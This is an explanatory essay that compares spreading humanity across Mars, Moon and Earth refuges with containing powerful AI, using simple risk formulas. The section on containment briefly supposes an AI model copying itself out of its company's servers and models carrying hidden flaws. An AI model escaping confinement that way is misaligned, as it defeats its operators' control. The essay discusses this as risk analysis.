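# Distributed Redundancy and Containment as Responses to Existential Risk

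## Two ways to reduce existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* for the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A loss of potential must be permanent to meet this definition. In Bostrom's example, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover. A similar empire that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, as would a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never rebuilt. The review *Extinction of the human species* includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias in the category alongside extinction.

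People have proposed two opposing strategies for lowering these risks. Redundancy means keeping several copies of something so that losing some does not mean losing all. For humanity, this means spreading people and vital systems over many places, and the best-known example is a settlement on Mars. Containment means keeping a dangerous thing in a few guarded places. For artificial intelligence (AI), this mainly means restricting who may hold, run or use a powerful model.

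Spreading humanity out and restricting access to a powerful AI might both reduce existential risk. Comparing them means asking which lowers the risk more and what control is lost under each. A settlement that can survive without supplies from Earth can also ignore instructions from Earth. Guarding a powerful AI in one place keeps it under someone's control, but everyone else then depends on whoever controls it.

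### What the terms cover

In engineering, redundancy can involve different systems as well as spare copies. The German research organisation Fraunhofer reproduces an international definition of redundancy as the provision of alternative systems, "identical or diverse", any one of which can do the job whatever happens to the others. Diversity matters a good deal because identical pumps have the same weak points, while pumps of different designs probably share fewer.

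People use "containment" more loosely. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses it to mean "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" for controlling a technology. He has guardrails in mind more than complete isolation, which he would reserve for extreme cases such as pathogens or rogue malware. The narrower sense, few holders under guard, is easier to compare with redundancy because the holders can be counted.

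Confinement, as distinct from containment, means keeping an AI system from acting beyond the bounds its operators set. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it could pass information only to the program that had called it. Letting only fifty vetted organisations use a company's best model would not stop the model from copying itself out of the company's servers if it were able and inclined to. A model that stays within its bounds may still help a malicious customer who has permission to use it.

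Perfect confinement would eliminate the risk, at least from accidents that start with the AI. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points out that even a vastly superhuman intelligence is no threat if it can neither communicate with the outside world nor act on it. But Sotos counts words as a means of acting on the world, so a perfectly confined AI could not even answer questions, which would make it of little use to anyone.

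### Copies to preserve

Suppose humanity occupies N sites, and a local disaster has probability p of destroying each one in a given period, such as a century. Suppose also that the sites fail independently, so losing one doesn't make losing another more likely. The chance of losing all of them is then p^N. If p is 0.1, that chance is 10% with one site, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. In this model, each new site divides the risk by ten, however many there already are.

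In practice, common-cause failure limits what redundancy can achieve. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety and security glossary defines it as the failure of two or more systems "due to a single specific event or cause". Its examples include a design flaw, a manufacturing flaw, a maintenance error, a natural event and a cascade that begins with some other failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has led the study of the problem. It matters there because three backup pumps provide little more protection than one if the same flood disables all three. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants still model such failures as important contributors to risk.

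Let c be the probability that a common cause destroys every site at once. Humanity can then perish in two ways. Either the common cause strikes, or it does not and separate local disasters happen to destroy all N sites anyway. The total probability is

c + (1 − c)p^N

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the chance of total loss is 10.9% with one site, 2.0% with two and 1.1% with three. A fourth site lowers it to 1.01%, and adding more sites can't bring it below 1%.

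Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how well copying protects against loss if survivors quickly replace lost copies. If copies fail independently, their number need only grow with the logarithm of time, which is very slow growth, to give some chance of surviving forever. This still holds when failures are partly correlated. By their formula, if half the copies always share one fate and the rest fail independently, eighteen copies give the same protection as ten fully independent ones. A cause that can destroy every copy is much worse. Beyond a certain number of copies, it accounts for most of the total risk, and Sandberg and Armstrong see no advantage in adding more.

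At the odds in the example above, a civilisation on one site has about one chance in 100,000 of lasting a hundred centuries. With three sites, the chance is 33% if survivors resettle each lost site before the next century begins. With an unlimited number of sites, it is 37%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first two extra sites, and after that only a lower c helps much.

Whether a disaster belongs in p or c depends on where the sites are. A very large asteroid is a common cause for ten cities on Earth but a local disaster for a civilisation on two planets. The classification is much less obvious for a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. A good part of the case for or against space settlement as a protection from AI depends on that classification.

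### Copies to guard

Now let N be the number of holders of something dangerous, such as a virus, a weapon or a powerful AI model. Each holder causes a catastrophe in the period with probability q, whether through malice, carelessness or failure to stop a thief. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

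For q = 0.01, this is 1% with one holder, 9.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, increases N.

Sotos applied the same reasoning to molecular biologists who know how to bring down civilisation. If there are 3,000 of them, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year, civilisation has a median remaining life of 231 years. If there are 30,000, the median is 23 years. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, which Sotos thinks is probably too low, so these lifespans are not forecasts. But for any small probability, ten times as many people with this knowledge means a tenth of the median remaining life. They need not be equally dangerous, since someone three times as likely to cause the catastrophe counts as three people.

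Sotos uses this arithmetic to argue that superintelligent AI deserves less attention than biotechnology. In a world with 3,000 such biologists, adding an AI exactly as dangerous as one of them would shorten the median by only 28 days. This assumes that the AI adds only one holder of the capability. An AI that copied itself, or taught thousands of people what the biologists know, would increase N by far more than one, and Sotos does expect specialised software to spread the capability in this way.

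q can be high even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the common good, and any of whom can take some step alone. If each follows their own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because one member who overrates its benefits is enough. A larger group is more likely to contain such a member. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

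### Why the same number helps in one case and hurts in the other

Redundancy fails only if every copy fails. One surviving community is enough, provided that it can feed itself and renew its people and equipment. Containment can fail as soon as one holder does, because one misused or escaped copy of a dangerous thing may be too many. The two formulas, with the same values as before, therefore run in opposite directions:

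| N | Chance of losing all N sites | Chance that at least one of N holders causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% |

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured p, c or q for a catastrophe of this size. Only the direction of change in each column applies to real cases.

Some measures, such as settling another planet, both reduce existential risk and add to it. A settlement is a spare copy of humanity, but it is also another place where somebody could build a weapon that reaches all the others. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that across a whole galaxy the added risk outweighs the protection, because even a tiny chance per star system adds up to near certainty. In a comment on that essay, the philosopher Toby Ord modeled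 both effects. He gave each planet a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Total risk per century falls from about 10% with one planet to about 1% with two, reaches its lowest point at around six, and then climbs to 63% with a million.

Ord calls the model overly simple and its parameters arbitrary. Different parameters would move the turning point considerably. But as long as each settlement has some fixed, independent chance of destroying all the others, there is a number of settlements beyond which adding more increases the overall risk.

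### What the second formula leaves out

The formula for holders assumes that one bad holder is enough, and that the others can do nothing about it. A debate about guards at nuclear sites shows why this assumption matters. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that adding guards can backfire, partly because every extra guard is another possible accomplice. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed but replied that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor. It has enough people to require that two always be present wherever one could cause a disaster. It can also better withstand a defection. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the defence is in serious trouble, but if one of twenty does, it should make little difference. Bunn adds that there is no public data on how strong these effects are, so we can't tell from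 this argument how many guards are too many.

A rule of that kind changes the probabilities a great deal. Suppose that a catastrophe takes two bad holders, each holder is bad with probability 0.01, and any two bad holders always find each other. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.4% with ten holders, compared with 1% for a single trusted holder. It stays below 1% for up to fifteen holders. With a hundred holders it is 26%, still well below the 63% that applies when one bad holder is enough.

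Separate holders of an AI model cannot by default stop each other from using it, since anyone with a complete copy can run it without permission. They may still be able to defend themselves, for example by using their own copies to find and repair the weaknesses that a malicious holder would attack. How much that helps depends on whether the technology is offence-dominant, meaning that attack is easier or takes fewer resources than defence. People disagree about this even for hypothetical wars between star systems. JordanStone expects attack to win, while Lukas Finnveden, replying to the essay, thinks defence is somewhat more likely to win because a target that moves unpredictably is hard to hit with a narrow beam from very far away.

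This also assumes that failures are independent. Correlated failures make redundancy less effective, but here they can reduce the risk added by each additional holder. Suppose a hundred holders have identical copies of one model, and the only danger is a hidden flaw in it. Either all the copies have the flaw or none does. If the flaw takes effect in every copy that has it, the chance of a catastrophe is the same with a hundred holders as with one, although with a hundred the trouble would start in a hundred places.

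Finally, the formula keeps q fixed as N shrinks, but q might rise. A sole holder of a very powerful AI would have no rival able to resist, so it might be more tempted to abuse its position, and more likely to succeed, than any one of ten. If being alone raised its q from 1% to 9.6%, it would be as dangerous as ten holders at 1% each. The damage could also be a permanent dystopia, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Suleyman, who badly wants containment, adds the condition that it must not be so invasive "as to invite a dystopia".

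## A self-sustaining settlement on the Moon or Mars

The best-known plan for a backup settlement for humanity comes from Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX. In 2016, Musk proposed sending at least a million people to Mars to found a self-sustaining city, one that could survive and renew its population and equipment without supplies from Earth (Schneid, *Elon Musk Postpones Mars Plans in Favor of Building “Moon City”*, 2026). By May 2025, the plan called for sending 500 landers to Mars in 2033, each carrying 300 tons of cargo, according to The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania*.

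On 8 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had already shifted its focus to "building a self-growing city on the Moon". He thought this was potentially achievable in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take "20+ years". He explained that ships can leave for Mars only once every 26 months, when the planets line up, and take six months to get there. SpaceX could launch to the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, so its engineers could correct mistakes much faster. Musk still plans to build a city on Mars and expects work on it to begin in about five to seven years. But he wrote in the post, which Schneid quotes, that his main aim is to secure civilisation's future, and he thinks a Moon city would do that sooner.

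The Moon's closeness to Earth makes a city there easier to build but probably a worse backup. A ship that reaches the Moon in two days can bring an infection before anyone on board feels ill, whereas a six-month voyage to Mars also serves as a quarantine. Robert Zubrin, a prominent advocate of settling Mars, objects that the Moon also lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, and has called the change of plan "a huge mistake".

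Musk has a poor record of predicting dates. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*, he suggested in 2016 that SpaceX could land on Mars by 2018. In 2020 he was "highly confident" of landing people there by 2026. In July 2026 he expected to carry up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, but admitted that the figure was rather outrageous when only a dozen or so people had ever been there (Folk, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, 2026). These plans depend on the Starship rocket, which has reached orbit. But according to Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, it must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

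There is also a commercial motive. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in early 2026 and wants to put data centres in orbit. Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk presented the lunar part of this plan to investors in August. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* that the company's share-listing documents describe factories that would make AI satellites from lunar materials and chips from Earth. A city built around such factories could come to a halt if the chips stopped arriving, even after decades of growth.

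NASA is moving more slowly. In November 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver equipment to the Moon. It plans to install power, cargo transport and communications there between 2029 and 2032, and to focus on making the outpost livable only after that.

### What colony models prove

*Colonization and Collapse* (Machado, Roldán-Correa and Schinazi, 2018) uses mathematical models of two populations to study whether scattering helps a population survive. In both, each individual gives birth at rate λ and dies of ordinary causes at rate μ, so the growth rate between collapses is λ − μ. Collapses strike a colony at rate a, so the average wait between them is 1/a. Each individual has the same chance of surviving a collapse, independently of the others. One population stays in a single colony. In the other, each survivor of a collapse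 founds a new colony, and each colony then collapses at its own random times.

The single colony has some chance of lasting forever only if an individual's chance of outliving a collapse is greater than

exp(−(λ − μ)/a)

For the scattered population, that chance need only be greater than

1 − (λ − μ)/a

The second formula applies when the population grows in good times, but at a rate below a. If λ − μ is half of a, the thresholds are 0.61 for one colony and 0.50 for many. A species whose members each have a 55% chance of surviving a collapse would therefore be certain to die out in one colony, but would have a chance of lasting if it spread across many.

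Scattered colonies suffer more collapses in total, and a small colony is easier to wipe out than a large one. But the colonies have good and bad luck at different times, which makes up for these disadvantages. A few collapses in quick succession can wipe out a single colony. Among many colonies, one that happens to avoid collapse for a long time grows very large, and its survivors can replace many colonies that failed early.

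Scattering helps more when growth is faster. If λ − μ is nine-tenths of a, the thresholds are 0.41 and 0.10, so scattering helps a lot. If λ − μ is only a tenth of a, the thresholds are 0.905 and 0.900, and scattering hardly matters.

The model is optimistic because it assumes that a lone survivor can found a colony without difficulty and always has somewhere to put it. Machado and colleagues also studied a version with limited space, in which each survivor picks a neighbouring site at random and dies if a colony is already there. With a finite number of sites, this population always dies out, however fast it breeds. Every colony has some chance of collapsing without leaving a successor, and eventually all of them do so before anyone can refill the empty sites. The theorem does not establish how long this takes, so the end might be extremely distant. It is consistent with Sandberg and Armstrong's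 result that the number of copies has to keep growing, if only very slowly, for there to be any chance of surviving forever. A city on the Moon and another on Mars would delay extinction, but no fixed number of cities could prevent it forever.

In some later models, scattering does harm. In *Evaluating Dispersion Strategies in Growth Models Subject to Geometric Catastrophes*, Vargas Junior, Machado and Roldán-Correa (2020) considered disasters that strike individuals one after another and stop at the first who survives, as some epidemics might. The survivors can move to a fixed number of new sites, but if several choose the same site, only one settles it. With two new sites, no method of scattering beats staying together. With three, whether scattering is better depends on how fast colonies grow and how likely individuals are to survive.

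Suppose survivors choose among three sites at random. If a colony adds four members in the average interval between disasters, and each person struck has a 0.3 chance of surviving, the formulas give a 50% chance of extinction if survivors scatter and 58% if they stay together. If the colony adds only one member per interval and the survival chance is 0.6, scattering raises the chance of extinction from 67% to 71%. Scattering breaks up a group that could have survived the next disaster, and it wastes people when several arrive at the same site.

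*Extinction Time in Growth Models Subject to Geometric Catastrophes* (Vargas Junior, Machado and Roldán-Correa, 2023) examines how long a population lasts when it is certain to die out. By its formulas, if a colony adds one member per interval and can spread perfectly over two new sites, scattering lengthens the population's average life from 1.67 intervals to 1.73 at a survival chance of 0.2. At a survival chance of 0.4, scattering shortens it from 5 intervals to 3.8.

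For human settlements to last, resettlement must outpace collapse. Some butterflies live in small groups in separate meadows, where a storm or a plant disease can kill a whole group. The species persists because stray butterflies recolonise the empty meadows faster than groups die out. Anders Sandberg's manuscript *Grand Futures* applies similar reasoning to civilisations, using a model in which all settlements eventually disappear if they collapse at least as fast as they found new ones.

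If settlements found new ones faster than they collapse, and there is always room for more, the chance of eventually losing them all is the collapse rate divided by the founding rate, raised to the power of the initial number of settlements. Suppose each settlement collapses after a thousand years on average and founds a new one every five hundred years on average. The chance of eventually losing them all is then 25% starting with two settlements and about 3% starting with five.

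This condition is demanding for Mars, because a Martian city would need to build ships and carry people back to a ruined Earth as well as feed itself. Without that ability, it would protect humanity from one disaster but leave it with only one home again.

### What a thousand people would need

The colony models rest on the assumption that a settlement can reproduce itself. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, examines what that would require. He distinguishes living beyond Earth with regular deliveries, as successive crews have done on the International Space Station for more than 25 years, from surviving without them. An independent population would also have to raise healthy children who could have children of their own, and replace every essential piece of equipment, including the machines that make the replacements.

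The main example is a settlement of 1,000 people with 30 tonnes of equipment each. To replace worn-out equipment and supply a population growing by 1% a year, the settlement needs about 1,810 tonnes of new equipment annually, given the assumed equipment lifetimes. Bringing all of it from Earth in landers carrying 20 tonnes each would take about 90 successful landings a year. Turyshev notes that engineers studying human missions to Mars consider payloads of roughly 20 tonnes, while robotic landings there have so far delivered about one tonne. The 300-ton landers in Musk's 2025 plan far exceed both figures.

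Making the equipment locally replaces this freight with a need for more power. Without any manufacturing, the settlement uses an average of 11.8 megawatts. More than half of that, 6.67 megawatts, lights the crops, and most of the rest runs the dehumidifiers and processes air, water and food. Manufacturing all of the new equipment adds 7.75 megawatts, for a total of 19.5. The total ranges from 17 to 26 megawatts for plausible equipment lifetimes, and from 13.5 to 59 if the energy needed for manufacturing also varies. The space reactor test that Turyshev cites was in the kilowatt class, thousands of times smaller.

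Factories also have to make equipment faster than it wears out. Suppose the settlers start with 3,000 tonnes of equipment and want 30,000. If their factories make 3,000 tonnes a year, they reach that target in about 13 years, compared with nine if nothing wore out. If the factories make only 1,000 tonnes a year, the stock levels off at around 19,900 tonnes, because by then equipment is wearing out as fast as the factories can replace it.

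A settlement can make most of its goods locally and still depend on Earth. Turyshev describes a small factory that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year after a three-year start-up period. Over ten years, it reduces the deliveries needed from Earth to 419 tonnes, down from 1,000, but at full output it still needs 16.1 tonnes of imported materials and support a year. Missing a few tonnes of imports can be fatal if they include the only sensors or catalysts for the air system, because surplus steel beams can't replace them.

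Medical supplies pose the same difficulty. The space station's portable blood analyser depends on refrigerated cartridges that keep for six months. Of the 91 medicines on the station with a recorded shelf life, 54 had a maximum of three years or less. On Mars, one missed delivery opportunity would leave 52 months between arrivals. Some medicines may remain effective after their labelled dates, but a settlement could not rely on that indefinitely and would need its own way to make or replace them.

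Cheap rockets make a settlement more affordable, but they can also delay its independence. If imports become cheaper, a company running a lunar city has less reason to pay for local factories that make the same goods. A commercially successful Moon city might therefore depend on Earth for a very long time, unless somebody paid for independence as insurance.

### Bodies, children and dates

The biggest unknown is human reproduction in low gravity. There is no record of a human pregnancy, birth or childhood in space. Mouse embryos have developed through their first few days on the International Space Station, and freeze-dried mouse sperm stored there for almost six years produced pups after fertilisation on Earth. These results are encouraging for the early stages, but neither experiment tested pregnancy, birth or growth to adulthood in low gravity, all of which a settlement would need.

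In one mouse experiment, females that spent 42 days in space could still become pregnant after returning, but their daughters had fewer litters and pups, and reduced ovarian reserves appeared in the next generation too. Researchers have not yet separated the effects of radiation and weightlessness from those of launch, landing and the mothers' own health. The mice lived in orbit, so the experiment could not test the effects of gravity on the Moon or Mars.

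Martian gravity is 38% of Earth's. In one experiment, mice at 67% of Earth's gravity kept their muscle function and type, while mice at 33% had only partial protection. Nobody knows whether 38% is enough to fully protect even mouse muscle. Lunar gravity is lower, at about 17% of Earth's, and after 25 or 26 days at that level, mice had nearly 30% less spongy bone in the thigh than control animals on the ground.

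Settlers could spin their homes if natural gravity proved too weak. On Mars, a centrifuge with a radius of about 207 metres, turning twice a minute, would produce the equivalent of Earth's gravity. Its floor would have to tilt by 68 degrees so that the combined force of the spin and Martian gravity felt like straight down. This might solve the gravity problem, but the whole population would then depend on a large moving machine. Settlers would also need separate protection from radiation. Turyshev calculates that covering the living and working areas of 1,000 people on Mars to the chosen standard would take 157,000 tonnes of local soil.

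Turyshev declines to give a single figure for how many people a settlement needs, because it depends on their ages, relationships and family sizes. Limiting the build-up of inbreeding to 5% over 40 generations would take about 390 "effective breeders", a measure that is usually well below the number of residents. Limiting it to 1% would take about 1,990. Frozen sperm and embryos could add genetic diversity without transporting the donors, but children would still need healthy pregnancies and people to raise them.

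This is why Turyshev concludes that completion of an independent population "cannot yet be dated". A project cannot finish before its longest chain of necessary steps does. Engineers can sometimes work on power, factories and landing systems in parallel, but they cannot speed up a human childhood. Learning whether people born in Martian gravity can have healthy children requires waiting for them to grow up. If they cannot, the settlers need another design and perhaps another generation of evidence. Any completion date has to allow time for these steps.

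Turyshev considers Earth-supplied lunar outposts and pilot factories plausible within 10 to 20 years, given sustained funding. Broad local industry would take several decades. Musk's ten-year lunar city is therefore possible only as a growing outpost that still needs Earth. It would have scientific and commercial value but would not yet be a backup for humanity.

### What a late settlement is worth

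A settlement that becomes independent in 2060 does nothing for a catastrophe in 2050. Turyshev expresses this with a formula for how much a settlement reduces the chance of losing everyone over a period of T years:

Δp = ∫₀ᵀ f_E(t) q_X(t) dt

Here f_E(t) describes how the chance of losing Earth's population is spread over time. q_X(t) is the chance that the settlement survives if Earth's population is lost at time t, which is zero until the settlement can live without Earth. The integral multiplies the two at each moment and adds up the products.

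Turyshev's example assumes a 1% chance of losing everyone on Earth in the next hundred years, spread evenly. If an independent settlement with a 90% chance of surviving such an event already existed, it would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.90 percentage points. If the settlement took 30 years to become independent, it would offer no protection against the first 30% of the risk, and the reduction would be 0.63 points. With a 60-year delay, the reduction would be 0.36 points.

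The timing of the danger matters as much as the delay. If half of the century's risk fell within the first 30 years, the reduction would be 0.45 points instead of 0.63. People who expect the coming decades to be unusually dangerous sometimes see that danger as a reason to hurry to space, but it is also a reason to prefer protection available sooner.

The 90% figure is an assumption, and the argument depends heavily on it. It has to account for both disasters that reach the settlement directly and those that kill it slowly by cutting off supplies. Turyshev lists shared pathogens, software, command systems and wars among the causes that could strike both places. (Whether a misaligned AI belongs on the list is a separate question.) In the redundancy formula, distance moves a disaster from the common-cause term to the local term only if the disaster cannot cross that distance and the settlement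 can survive without Earth.

Even a useful settlement may be a poor purchase. Turyshev compares it with an alternative, such as preventing catastrophes or building shelters on Earth, and finds that the settlement is preferable only if

V p_E (q_X − e_A) + (B_X − B_A) > C_X − C_A

V is the value placed on avoiding the loss of everyone, and p_E is the chance of the catastrophe. q_X is again the settlement's chance of surviving it, and e_A is the proportion of the risk that the alternative would remove. The B terms are other benefits, such as scientific discoveries, and the C terms are costs. The extra protection and other benefits must be worth more than the extra cost.

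Suppose the settlement costs one-thousandth of V more than an alternative that removes half of the risk, and their other benefits are equal. If the settlement has a 90% chance of surviving the catastrophe, it is the better choice when the catastrophe's probability is above 0.25%. If its chance of surviving is only 60%, that probability must be above 1%. If its chance of surviving is 50% or lower, protection alone can't justify choosing the settlement, however probable the catastrophe is, because the alternative costs less and protects at least as well.

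These thresholds assume that both options are available immediately. If the settlement is delayed by 30 years and the risk is spread evenly over the century, its average protection falls from 90% to 63%. The threshold rises from 0.25% to about 0.77%, provided that the alternative is still available immediately. If the delay exceeds about 44 years, the settlement provides less average protection than the alternative.

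People who care greatly about future generations may give V an enormous value, which makes almost any cost look small. But a large V doesn't favor a settlement over the alternative, because it multiplies the benefits of both. It does strengthen the case for funding both. If a measure on Earth removed half of the risk and a settlement survived 90% of the remaining catastrophes, the settlement would remove another 45% of the original risk. Choosing between them matters most when money, engineers or political attention are limited.

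Toby Ord was similarly cautious in *The Precipice* (2020). He accepted that space settlement would reduce some existential risks, but doubted that it would do much about several of the largest in the next century, or that it was the cheapest way to deal with the others.

### The dispute over whether to go

Some philosophers object to settling Mars even if it is feasible. In *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars*, Ian Stoner (2017) gives two moral arguments, one about limits on invasive and destructive methods of scientific investigation and the other about how people should behave in a wilderness. A settlement would disturb the ground and bring microbes, which could make it much harder to learn whether Mars ever had life of its own. Of the popular reasons for sending people there, Stoner finds that only scientific curiosity withstands scrutiny.

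In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Joseph Gottlieb replied that reducing existential risk is important enough to outweigh any duty to conserve Mars for science. Gottlieb takes no position on whether there is such a duty. The argument is meant to show that it is permissible to settle Mars. A duty to settle it would need a further argument, and Gottlieb discusses what that argument would have to show, including how much weight people should give to benefits in the distant future.

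Turyshev's comparison bears on this disagreement because saving humanity is a very good reason to damage a scientific site if there is no other way to do it, but a weaker one if a shelter on Earth would provide the same protection. Gottlieb's case that settlement is permissible therefore depends partly on how much protection it would add to the best alternatives, and a case for a duty to settle would depend on this even more. Building the first city on the Moon instead would avoid some of Stoner's objection, since the search for past life is much less at stake there, although anyone who values untouched wilderness could still object.

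In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), Émile Torres recommends delaying settlement because it could lead to wars that cause suffering on a vast scale. Torres expects people who spread through space to diverge in their bodies, cultures and values until they have little in common. They would live too far apart for a shared government to keep the peace, and would have enormously powerful weapons. Each civilisation would have reason to fear the others and perhaps to strike first.

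In a 2019 reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković agrees that the risk of great suffering belongs in any discussion of humanity's future in space. But he is unpersuaded by Torres's claim that fear and conflict are inevitable, and worries that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future. On this view delay is dangerous, because a civilisation that never leaves Earth remains exposed to whatever eventually makes Earth uninhabitable.

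Torres's argument is stronger for distant stars than for the Moon or Mars. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Settlers on Mars would have to handle an air leak without waiting for instructions from Earth, but they could still negotiate treaties, accept inspections and take part in common institutions. They also would not become a different species within a few decades.

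War would also be possible between Earth and a settlement as close as the Moon. The electromagnetic launcher that Musk wants to build there to send satellites into space could, in principle, throw rocks at Earth. As long as a lunar city needed food or medicine from Earth, its residents would have a strong reason not to use the launcher as a weapon. The city would have to be independent to be useful as a backup, but independence would remove that reason.

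Turyshev's formulas can account for this danger by subtracting any catastrophe risk the settlement creates from the risk it removes. In the example with a 30-year delay, the settlement reduces the chance of losing everyone by 0.63 percentage points over a century. If it also added more than a 0.63% chance (about one in 160) of a war that killed everyone, humanity would be safer without it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability. This calculation also leaves out the outcomes that trouble Torres most, because a war could cause immense suffering and still leave survivors.

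Tyranny could also arise inside the settlement. Turyshev warns that a single organisation controlling the residents' air, water, jobs, transport and health records could use their dependence to coerce them. People on Earth can sometimes flee an oppressive government, but residents of Mars could not even go outside without equipment that the same organisation might own. Turyshev's proposed safeguards include guaranteed basic services, independent safety oversight and a say for residents in how the settlement is run. Separate air and power systems under different owners would also help, and would make an accident less likely to destroy the settlement.

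## Refuges, islands and vaults on Earth

People in a refuge on Earth only have to survive until they can leave. Unlike settlers on Mars, they will eventually have breathable air and farmland outside, and they know that children can grow up in Earth's gravity. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green think that adequate shelters on Earth could let people survive most of the catastrophes they could survive in a temporary base on the Moon or Mars. Their exceptions include very large asteroid impacts, several lethal diseases circulating for a long time, and massive, irreversible warming.

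In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) uses "refuge" to mean a place designed both to survive a global catastrophe and to help with the recovery. Most existing shelters are meant only for short-term survival. Switzerland's 300,000 communal bunkers have more places than the country has residents, but they hold food for only four and a half months.

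### What a refuge needs

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists many requirements for a good refuge. It should be isolated from the disaster, secret from hostile survivors and self-sufficient. People should live in it all the time, because a catastrophe may come without warning. There should be enough of them to repopulate the world, and they should have seeds, tools and libraries to help them rebuild, as well as a way to tell when it is safe to come out. People outside should also be able to reach the refuge, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it secret.

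Baum and colleagues' "gold standard" for refuges is surface-independence, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. Feeding people there is difficult, and stockpiled food takes up a lot of room. Growing crops also freshens the air but could make the refuge less independent of the surface. Making food chemically takes less energy than growing it, though the food may be less pleasant to eat. An underground refuge must also get rid of its waste heat or it will slowly overheat. Its builders might run pipes into the surrounding rock or choose a site near flowing groundwater or in ice.

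*Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (Jebari, 2014) describes an underground refuge for about 150 people, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and provisions for at least a few decades. The state would draft residents much as it drafts jurors and replace them every year or so. New arrivals would spend a few weeks in quarantine. A shelter that people enter only in an emergency would fail against a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms, since someone fleeing could bring it in.

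The residents could seal the refuge from the inside. Jebari worries that they might open it too early, perhaps to look for relatives, and suggests a temporary automatic lock or a rule that a majority must agree to open the door. Even if it cost ten times as much as a large nuclear submarine, the refuge would come to about $20 billion, a small fraction of Jebari's estimate for a Moon colony.

### Too small, too large or too slow

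Beckstead doubts that such refuges would make much difference. A refuge would matter only if a global catastrophe occurred, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilisation recover when survivors elsewhere could not do so alone. If the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10%, the refuge has a 50% chance of surviving it, and there is then a 5% chance that the refuge makes the difference, the overall chance that it rescues humanity's future is 0.25%.

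Beckstead focuses mainly on the last two conditions, ruling out catastrophes in which a refuge would make little difference. Some are "overkill" because they would probably kill the people in the refuge too, such as a runaway AI, an alien invasion or self-replicating nanotechnology. Others are "underkill", such as earthquakes and hurricanes, which leave more than enough people and resources outside for recovery. Beckstead also excludes climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, because they damage the environment for so long that waiting underground would help little.

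A refuge would be most valuable if only its residents survived a period of intense destruction, but Beckstead finds few ways for this to happen. A 1979 US government report estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days, which would leave many survivors even in the countries under attack.

That leaves two candidates, the cobalt bomb and a pandemic engineered to cause extinction. The cobalt bomb is a hypothetical nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. There is no public record of anyone building one, and it would be very hard to distribute the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone. To kill everyone, an engineered pandemic would have to reach submarine crews and more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples, the latter perhaps by deliberate spraying from aircraft. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear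 submarines, which typically carried more than a hundred people and could stay underwater for over 90 days.

These existing populations reduce what a new refuge would add, but do not fully replace it. A hunter-gatherer community might survive a pandemic but never develop modern industry, and Beckstead accepts that people from a well-stocked refuge might be more likely to rebuild an advanced civilisation. This possible advantage matters a lot because a permanent failure to rebuild would also be an existential catastrophe.

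Refuges are more likely to be useful in slower disasters. Nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a supervolcano could put enough soot or dust into the air to ruin harvests around the world. A refuge's food supply would be tiny compared with the world's remaining grain, livestock and fish. But if there were only enough food to keep a tenth of the survivors alive until harvests recovered, everyone could starve if they shared it equally. People in a secret, isolated refuge could keep their own supply. An armed group that seized a grain store could also do this, so even in this case the refuge might not be essential.

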